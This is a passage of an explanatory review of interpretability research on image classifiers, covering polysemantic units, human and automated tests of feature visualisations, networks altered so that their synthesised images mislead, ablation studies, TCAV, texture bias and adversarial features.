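Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning unit too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. This is the most relevant objection for image classifiers, since the case that 4e:55 has a single meaning depends on how broadly people interpret "V shape".

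Nanda also worries that people may understand some of what a unit does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times reports that he thinks a unit for pointed objects could play a quite different role when it is active together with a unit for socks. Even perfect descriptions of single units would not rule this out. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups.

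Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. The summary also reports an objection from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Potts's criticism seems too strong for InceptionV1, because others can test the V-shape account's predictions. Hilton's figure concerns much larger models and is not direct evidence about whether 4e:55 has one meaning.

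Cammarata has accepted part of this criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, he says that some people have taken his claims too far, that his results are not a full solution, and that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question. The last point matters most for comparing his account with Gorton's, because her features are combinations of units.

### How Gorton's evidence bears on the dispute

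The missing curve detectors show that studying units one at a time can overlook useful features, but they are weaker evidence that the network represents unrelated things in the same unit. If one unit prefers a curve at 0 degrees and another prefers one at 40 degrees, a combination of the two may respond most to a curve at 20 degrees. The sum of the vertical-edge and horizontal-edge filters responded most to a diagonal edge for the same reason. Cammarata could accept such features as ordinary combinations of related units.

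Unit 376, the boundary detector that responds more strongly to fur, also fits his account. A general boundary detector could have extended its response to a kind of boundary common in photographs of animals. The autoencoder separates the two parts of the response, but they are clearly related.

Unit 359 is a stronger challenge to Cammarata's view than 4e:55. Its two preferred patterns are both curves, but the single-orientation curve detectors in the same layer are inhibited by curves at orientations very different from their own. Calling unit 359 a "curve detector" would therefore hide a distinction that matters in that layer. However, it is only one unit, and Gorton didn't test whether later units separate its two meanings.

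Gorton studied the early layers of the original InceptionV1, while Cammarata's figure of 99 to 100% is for the last layer of a redesigned network, so they could both be right. Training Gorton's autoencoders on Cammarata's network would compare the two directly. If each unit in that network already stands for one feature, most of the autoencoder's features should line up with a single unit, and few clear features should be missing from the units. If the autoencoder again finds missing curve detectors and splits units like 359, the redesigned network still needs to be studied through combinations of units.

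## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from pictures of what excites it?

People can disagree about whether the photographs that excite a unit show that it stands for one thing. It is easier to measure whether those photographs help people predict what else the unit will respond to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed an experiment to measure this.

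### The forced-choice task

A participant sees up to nine reference images that excite a unit strongly and, usually, an equal number that excite it weakly. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between them. One excites the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the one that excites it strongly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

In this task, the network determines the right answer. If a unit's top photographs all show clocks, most people will find the label "clock detector" plausible, but their agreement is weak evidence because they are all looking at the same pictures. If the unit really detects curves, the next strong photograph might show a wheel, and someone relying on the label would have no reason to choose it. Participants don't have to describe the unit, so the task also works for units with no convenient name.

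The task measures how predictable a unit is, so a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, can still score highly. If the strong reference images show five cats and four cars, for example, a participant can easily pick a new cat over a teapot.

Scores are also easier to interpret after allowing for guessing. If participants know the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 80% would then mean they knew the answer in 60% of the trials.

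### Photographs and synthesised images

Borowski and colleagues first tested ten people familiar with convolutional networks on 45 units from InceptionV1. They picked 36 of the units at random and the other nine because those looked easy to interpret. The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised images, 92% of the time with photographs, and close to chance without any reference images. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly.

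A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied how many reference images participants saw:

| Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |

Accuracy with synthesised images was ten points higher in the first experiment, although it also used nine strong and nine weak images. The size of the benefit therefore seems to vary with the units and people tested. Experts and laypeople did about equally well. In the first experiment, the nine hand-picked units were only slightly easier than the random ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine units are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

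Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but a participant can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a unit responds to grass and its top photographs show horses in fields. A participant who thinks it detects horses will still correctly choose another photograph of a horse in a field.

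### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made this harder by using two copies of the same photograph as the query images. Each copy has a plain square covering part of it, placed where it reduces the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants pick the copy that excites the unit more. If the photograph shows a horse on grass and the unit responds to grass, they should pick the copy in which the grass is visible, even if the square hides the horse.

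The experiment used 18 InceptionV1 units, two from each of nine layers, and five groups of 50 online participants. Four of the groups each saw a different kind of reference image: synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images.

Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw synthesised images. The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Two of the researchers took the same test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, so the participants' carelessness probably doesn't explain their low scores.

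People can beat chance without reference images by assuming that a unit responds to the main object in the photograph. The team calculated that always picking the copy with the main object more visible would be right about 63% of the time, as would always picking the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. Participants who had seen pictures of what excites the unit did only about four percentage points better than these two rules, which use no information about the unit.

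This result is disappointing for synthesised images, because researchers use them largely to separate what excites a unit from what merely appears beside it. However, the test is coarse, since each square covers about 16% of the image. A square may hide a dog's eyes and fur together, and a participant who thinks the unit detects eyes will then give the same answer as one who thinks it detects fur.

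Accuracy also varied greatly between units, with most close to or just above chance and a few much higher. Participants tended to do better when the two copies produced very different activations, so some errors may come from trials in which the choice of patch made little difference to the unit.

### Larger and newer networks

There are two reasons to expect units in larger and newer networks to be easier to predict. Networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise. And if superposition causes mixed units, larger networks should have fewer of them.

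Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the forced-choice task on nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The team picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit.

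With photographs as reference images, people's accuracy was around 80% for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and accuracy was lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for InceptionV1. Photographs again helped more than synthesised images for every network where the team tested both.

Synthesised images were clearly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the idea that some of the noise in synthesised images comes from the same weakness that makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. InceptionV1 may have had an advantage with these images, because researchers developed the synthesis method mainly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network to reduce this bias.

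The results are only weak evidence against superposition, because a larger network may learn more features and so not necessarily have more units per feature. Polysemantic units can also be predictable, so having fewer of them wouldn't necessarily raise the scores.

### What easy queries conceal

All of these scores come from extreme query images. Borowski and colleagues always took the strong query image from the 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that excited the unit most. They chose such images to find out how well people could do under the best conditions.

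Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme query images for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP. They kept the same reference images but took the query images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and was close to chance with synthesised images. An image at that percentile still excites the unit strongly, but in a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 would excite it more.

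The units that were easiest to predict at the extremes were not reliably the easiest in the harder versions of the task, so researchers can't use the easy version to identify the units that people understand well overall.

Testing people on weaker activations might be unfair if these have a different cause from the strong ones in the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by looking at how often each level of activation occurs. They found a single peak with a smooth tail and concluded that the query images in the harder versions should reflect the same behaviour as the extreme ones. But a smooth tail can also come from two causes, such as a strong response to dog faces and a moderate one to cars, if both responses vary enough to overlap. In that case, the low scores would correctly reflect that the top images don't show everything that excites the unit.

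### Scores without human judges

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every unit in InceptionV1 with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Automated methods replace the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look.

Klindt and colleagues had a program do the same task as the participants. The program compared each query image with the nine images that excite the unit most and picked the query image with the closest match. Its choices agreed moderately well with people's for early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but less well for later layers.

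They also developed a simpler score, the average similarity between the five images that most excite a unit, and used it to compare single units with combinations of units. To find the combinations, they grouped images that produced similar activations across an early layer of a ResNet-50 and treated the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than single units.

Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from macaque IT. One dataset had 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, and another had 159 cells from a face-selective area and 2,100 pictures of faces. They also applied it to a third dataset, of brain scans from eight people. In all three datasets, the combinations were easier to interpret than single cells or voxels.

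However, combinations also scored higher than units in networks with random weights. Grouping images by activation probably brings similar-looking images together even if the network has learned nothing, so the higher scores are weak evidence that training stores features in combinations of units. The brain data have a further problem, because human judgements support the similarity measure only for early layers, whereas IT cells respond to faces and objects. Klindt and colleagues did get similar results for some of the brain data with measures based on colour and on object category, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on one measure.

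#### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a better similarity measure, DreamSim, which its developers had trained to match human judgements. For a query image q, the program calculates its average similarity to the strong reference images and subtracts its average similarity to the weak ones. If Δ(q) is this difference, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

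p = σ(α(Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)))

Here q₊ is the strong query image, q₋ is the weak one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The constant α sets how far p moves from 0.5 for a given difference in similarity. Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so with α = 5, p = σ(5 × (0.3 − (−0.1))) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 pairs of query images.

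The team fitted α to human scores for 5% of the units from the 2023 study. Over all the units in that study, the correlation between the MIS and the human scores was 0.80. The team estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because each human score is an average over about 30 people and so contains some noise.

They also tested the MIS on new units. In both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then had 236 people do the task. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easiest and the low-scoring ones hardest, with randomly chosen units in between. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, because the team made the predictions before collecting the responses.

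#### What the automated score found

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human judges. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Much research on features uses InceptionV1 and may therefore give too favourable an impression of other networks.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. A group of units with scores near chance could explain most of the differences between networks. Wider convolutional layers tended to score higher, as expected under superposition, but other differences between wide and narrow layers could also explain this.

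The score also changed as a ResNet-50 was trained. It was above chance before training, apparently because many untrained units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then fell over the remaining 99 passes while accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex features that are harder for people to recognise. If so, training a network to maximise the score might just keep its features simple.

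In an exploratory test, a network's units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder did not differ systematically in MIS. This doesn't support the view that autoencoder features are easier to understand. It doesn't refute Gorton's examples either, because if people could already predict a unit's behaviour, separating its two meanings with an autoencoder would not necessarily raise the score.

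The MIS has the same weakness as the original task, since it normally uses the most extreme query images. The program can use less extreme ones, but the agreement with people described above was measured with the most extreme images.

### Can a synthesised image be trusted?

People did worse with synthesised images than with photographs in the forced-choice tests, which could mean that the synthesised images are hard to read or that they are misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines the second possibility in three ways.

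#### Networks built to mislead

They first altered InceptionV1 so that a unit's synthesised image would have nothing to do with its response to photographs. Suppose F is the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image or for the noise from which synthesis starts. The altered unit, A, combines them:

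B = max(D − kE, 0)

C = max(F − k(1 − E), 0)

A = B + C

Because the constant k is very large, E determines which signal unit A passes on. For a photograph, E is 1, which makes B 0, so A equals F and the unit responds to feathers. During synthesis, E is 0, which makes C 0, so A equals D and the optimiser produces a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that every unit in the last layer had the synthesised image of another unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units produce an image of the Mona Lisa.

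A second method, which doesn't need a classifier, adds a term to each unit's output. The term is zero for every training photograph and becomes active only when the activation would be higher than any of those photographs produces. Synthesised images reach that range, so the added term determines what they look like. With this method, the images synthesised for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 were nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

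Both methods require control of the network, so they don't show that ordinary networks mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues think such an attack may rarely be realistic, but it would matter if a company gave its network to an outside auditor who relied on synthesised images. Using photographs instead would not fully protect the auditor, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate which photographs excite a unit most.

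#### Different paths through an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether something similar happens in an unaltered InceptionV1. They used the units that output the class scores, because the correct label of each is known. If the synthesised image for "cat" shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

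For each layer, they calculated the correlation between the activations from a photograph and those from a synthesised image of the same class. They then rescaled the result so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with a synthesised cat as with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

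They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. The evidence supports a somewhat narrower claim, that synthesised images and photographs produce different activity on the way to the same class score. The correlation covers all the units in a layer, including many that may hardly affect that score. For example, two photographs of cats might both activate units for carpets and sofas, which a synthesised cat would not. A comparison weighted by each unit's effect on the class score would be more informative. The test also covers only class units and one synthesis method, so the result may be different for a curve detector in an early layer.

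#### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that synthesised images can't guarantee good predictions without strong assumptions about the unit. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and returns an activation from 0 to 1. They assume that synthesis works perfectly, so a person knows which images give the lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. They then ask how well the person can predict f(x) for another image x.

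Without using the pictures at all, a person can always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations, f_min and f_max. The error is then at most

(f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem implies that no way of using the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit f, another unit f′ has the same two extreme images and the same extreme activations, but the prediction for f′ is off by at least this much on some image. A second theorem implies that the pictures can't even guarantee correctly telling whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

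These results hold for neural networks in general, for trained ones, and even for much simpler functions. Suppose one unit takes two pixels as input and computes 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second, while another unit has the weights swapped. Both output 0 when both pixels are black and 1 when both are white, so their extreme images are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. Among the functions Geirhos and colleagues list, guarantees about a function's output are possible only for constants, for linear functions of a single input, and to some extent for functions known to change very slowly.

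The result for linear functions depends on which images the optimiser may use. If the images had a fixed norm instead of a fixed pixel range, the two units above would produce different pictures, each a scaled copy of the unit's own weights. The choice of constraint therefore affects what a synthesised image can reveal, although this doesn't solve the method's problems in deep networks.

The theorems also require predictions to hold for every possible image, including ones that look like noise, while the forced-choice task uses photographs and measures average accuracy. People can therefore score 82% with synthesised images without contradicting the proof. The proof also assumes that a person has only the two extreme images and their activations, whereas researchers often have several varied images, photographs and the network's weights as well. More examples alone would not guarantee correct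 predictions for an arbitrary function, since no finite set of images determines its behaviour on the others, but knowing the weights can rule out many alternatives.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses about a unit and using other evidence to confirm them. Cammarata and colleagues did this with the curve detectors, but researchers have much less evidence about most units.

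## Do recognisable features drive the classification?

Even a unit that people can recognise and predict may have little effect on the label the network assigns. Researchers have tested whether networks rely on such features by switching off units, retraining networks and altering photographs, with mixed results.

### Class selectivity and ablation

Some units respond mainly to one class, and it seems natural to expect that these matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

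selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit's class selectivity index is (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest). The unit's activation is averaged over its whole feature map and over all images of each class. μ_max is the highest of these class averages, and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on zebras and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to zebras scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

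They then switched off one unit at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a convolutional network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing the others.

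Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images that excite them, may be misleading. But class selectivity is a poor measure of whether people can recognise what a unit detects. Curve detectors are among the best-understood units, yet they would score low because they respond to clocks, wheels and cups. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their result is evidence against the special importance of units selective for a class, such as zebras, but not against that of units that detect a feature, such as stripes.

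### Overall accuracy and accuracy on one class

Averaging over all classes can also hide a unit's effect. If removing a unit lowers a network's accuracy by 50 percentage points on only one of 365 classes, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately.

One unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

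Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes would make almost any change look damaging, especially with only 200 test images per class. The earlier comparison with random directions helps to rule this out, because the worst-hit class was picked in the same way for each random direction and the drops were generally smaller.

The per-class results also explain why Morcos and colleagues found little link between a unit's selectivity and its effect on overall accuracy. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class, but not a larger drop overall. Accuracy on some classes even rose slightly, which partly offset the losses on others.

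Zhou, Sun and colleagues then tested whether a unit's match with labelled concepts predicts which class it matters to most. They fitted a simple classifier to the units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. It correctly predicted the most affected class for 38.7% of units. This is good evidence that recognisable content is related to a unit's effect, though the chance of guessing correctly may be higher than one in 365 if some classes come up often. Predictions based on class selectivity were almost as accurate (38.1%), so the concepts added little information beyond the unit's average activity on each class.

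#### Small groups of units

Bau and colleagues looked at groups of units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on the training images, then tested the effect of removing groups on new images. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing larger groups had these effects:

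| Units switched off | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

So 20 units carried nearly all of the layer's information about ski resorts, and the other classes hardly depended on them. The pattern was similar for the other scenes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units left its accuracy at 53.0%, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

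Bau and colleagues chose these units by their effect on classification, not by how recognisable they were. The experiment therefore shows that each class depends on a few units, but not that all of those units have a clear meaning. Bau and colleagues do report that units important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that units vary widely in importance. Some mattered to most classes, some mattered only to particular ones, and some didn't matter at all.

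### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. It can't tell us whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training objective to

E − αS

where E is the usual classification error and S is the average selectivity of the units. Training minimises the whole expression, so a positive α encourages class-selective units and a negative α discourages them.

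They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet from 20 random starts for each setting:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |

Reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered the accuracy of a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by only about 2 points. Even the smallest increase in selectivity tested reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy, and the largest brought it down to about 25%.

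A network could satisfy this penalty by moving its class-selective responses from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty got stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. Those layers, which are closest to the class scores, may therefore have kept much of their class-selective responses in combinations of units.

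These experiments show that a convolutional network can classify well when retrained to have much less class selectivity. But an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has learned, which would fit Bau and colleagues' results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that examining class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring".

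*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training images. Selective units could therefore help a network learn even if the finished network doesn't need them.

### Concept activation vectors

All of these experiments start from units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead start from a concept that a person chooses, such as "striped", and ask whether it influences a class such as "zebra". Their method, TCAV, has four steps:

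1. Collect photographs that show the concept and a set of random photographs, and record one layer's activations for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing toward the concept, is the concept activation vector, v.
3. For each photograph of the class, calculate how fast the class score would rise if the activations moved a tiny distance along v.
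4. Report the share of photographs for which the class score would rise.

The quantity in the third step is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of the layer's activations for image x, and h is the part of the network that turns them into the class score. The gradient ∇h lists how much the score would change with each activation, and v has length 1.

Suppose a layer has two units and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradients for three zebra photographs are (1, 0), (0.01, 0) and (−0.5, 0.2), the derivatives along that vector are 0.8, 0.008 and −0.28. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67.

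#### Comparison with random concepts

Any set of photographs produces a vector, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random photographs each time. A meaningless vector should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so they keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

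The concepts that passed the test were mostly plausible. "Striped" mattered for zebras and "red" for fire engines. With only 30 photographs per concept, the method also showed that arms mattered for dumbbells, presumably because people are often holding them.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions, so a network that still recognised cabs must have been using the picture. Accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture both stayed high for cabs, and both rose for cucumbers as the captions became less reliable. This is a better test than checking whether the results look sensible, although a caption is much easier to separate from a picture than stripes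 are from fur.

#### What the score establishes

A high score that passes the test shows that moving the activations slightly along the vector raises the class score for most images of that class, but not by how much. In the example above, 0.008 counts the same as 0.8. If a layer feeds directly into the class scores through a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every image, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, even when the influence is weak.

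Passing the significance test doesn't guarantee a large effect either. If the scores from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would be enough to pass.

The vector also may not represent the concept people have in mind. If most of the "striped" photographs show clothing, the vector may partly detect fabric. All 500 runs use the same concept photographs, so repeating the procedure would not reveal this. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, so the vector probably responds to suits or ties as well as to anything specific to executives.

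Finally, the score describes a class and not a single decision, which the network may base on something else.

### Changing the image

If a feature matters, changing it in the image should change the label. This avoids having to find the right unit or direction first.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly classified these images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, it relied much more on shape. The preference for texture therefore comes at least partly from the training images, and convolutional networks can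 learn to use shape instead.

This makes it more likely that a unit named a dog detector actually detects fur. However, the experiment shows only which cue the network follows when the two conflict. In an ordinary photograph they agree, and the network may use both.

An activation atlas can suggest which changes to try. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced these maps in *Activation Atlas*. They recorded a layer's activations for many photographs, arranged them so that similar ones lay close together, and divided the resulting map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and synthesised an image to match the average. A reader can then see which regions of the map favour one class over another.

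When Carter and colleagues compared woks with frying pans in InceptionV1, some of the synthesised images that favoured "wok" resembled noodles. They added a picture of noodles to a photograph of a frying pan, and the network labelled it a wok. The synthesised images alone would have been weak evidence, but they led to a prediction that the edited photograph could have proved wrong. The result shows that noodles can change the network's choice between the two classes, but not that it needs noodles to recognise a wok, since it may recognise an empty one by its shape.

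### Patterns people cannot recognise

Both tests involve features that people can name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network can also learn to classify from patterns that people don't notice.

Some researchers distinguish robust features, which still indicate the right class after someone makes small changes to an image, from non-robust ones, which don't. Suppose a faint pattern makes certain pixels 0.01 brighter in most cat photographs and 0.01 darker in most dog photographs. A network could use the pattern to classify ordinary photographs well. But darkening those pixels by 0.02 in a cat photograph would give it the dog pattern, and nobody would see the difference.

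To find out whether non-robust features are enough for classification, the researchers did the following:

1. They took each training photograph and picked a new class for it at random.
2. They altered the photograph very slightly, so that an existing network assigned it to the new class.
3. They labelled the photograph with the new class and trained a second network on the result.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with one photograph of a dog labelled "cat" and another labelled "ship". Yet the second network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It could not have learned this from the visible objects, which had no connection to the labels, so the faint alterations must have contained patterns that also help to identify the classes in unaltered photographs.

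Explanations based on features people can name can miss other features that affect the classification. Suppose a unit responds to dog faces and also to a faint pattern common in photographs of dogs. The label "dog face" would pass most of the tests described so far, and switching the unit off would make the network worse at recognising dogs. But some of that drop in performance would come from no longer detecting the faint pattern, which the label does not cover.

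The experiment doesn't show how much ordinary networks depend on such patterns. The second network could learn only from them, but an ordinary network can also use visible features. The alterations changed the first network's answers, so we know it responds to the patterns, but we don't know how much of its accuracy depends on them.

#### Superposition as an alternative

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to interference between features in superposition. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "cat", activating one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the network's measure of "cat", but activating all 100 by 0.1 adds 1, as much as a real cat. An attacker can choose changes to an image that activate this many overlapping features at once, which ordinary photographs rarely do.

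On this view, the strange patterns are mixtures of useful features, which a second network can learn from. The features might still be recognisable when separated, which would make the network easier to interpret than if it were full of useful patterns that people can't perceive.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild them. The sparser the features, the more of them a network stored in superposition, and the easier it generally was to attack. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already found this relationship, but its researchers were hesitant to apply it to real networks. To test the reverse, Gorton and Lewis trained the small networks on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. The networks became harder to attack and used less superposition.

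They then tested versions of ResNet-18, a real convolutional network, trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly there, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and used the reconstruction error as a substitute. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately. In the last stage of the network, ordinary photographs activated 126 autoencoder features on average, while photographs altered by a strong attack activated 351.

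Both results fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. A network trained to resist attacks may ignore fine detail, so its activations could contain less to rebuild. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs may need more features to describe unusual activations, whatever caused them. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that superposition may be only one of several causes. The evidence from small networks is stronger, because they could control superposition there and measure it exactly.

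### Switching off autoencoder features

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether autoencoder features affect a convolutional network's decisions. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy, and fitted an autoencoder with 8,192 features to its last convolutional stage.

Sharma picked eight features that seemed to detect things like landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows. For each feature, he took the 50 image patches that activated it most. He blurred the patch, or the patch and its neighbours, and separately switched off the feature itself. As a control, he did the same to random patches and random features. The table shows how often the predicted aircraft changed:

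| Change | Chosen feature | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a block of 3×3 patches | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Switch off the feature at every position | 0% | 0% |

The features therefore identified parts of the image that mattered to the classification, but no single feature was decisive. Switching off one feature everywhere reduced the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, while blurring the 3×3 block reduced it by 4.5.

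Both controls have a weakness. A random block may fall on sky or runway, so the comparison can't show that the landing gear matters more than any other part of the plane. Most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive at any given position, so switching off a random one would usually change nothing.

Sharma's results also show that class selectivity can be a poor guide to a feature's importance. The 50 patches that most activated one landing-gear feature all came from Boeing 737s, but blurring the surrounding block changed only 4% of the predictions. For the least class-specific of the eight features, which responded mainly to fairings under the wings, blurring changed 54%. Eight hand-picked features are too few to establish a general pattern, and the network may simply have been more certain about 737s.

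Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested what causes features to activate in a vision transformer from CLIP, which is not convolutional. They estimated how much each patch of an image contributed to a feature's activation, then added patches to a blank image, starting with those that contributed most. The activation recovered faster than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. One feature was most active on a patch of background, but spilled pills elsewhere in the image triggered it.

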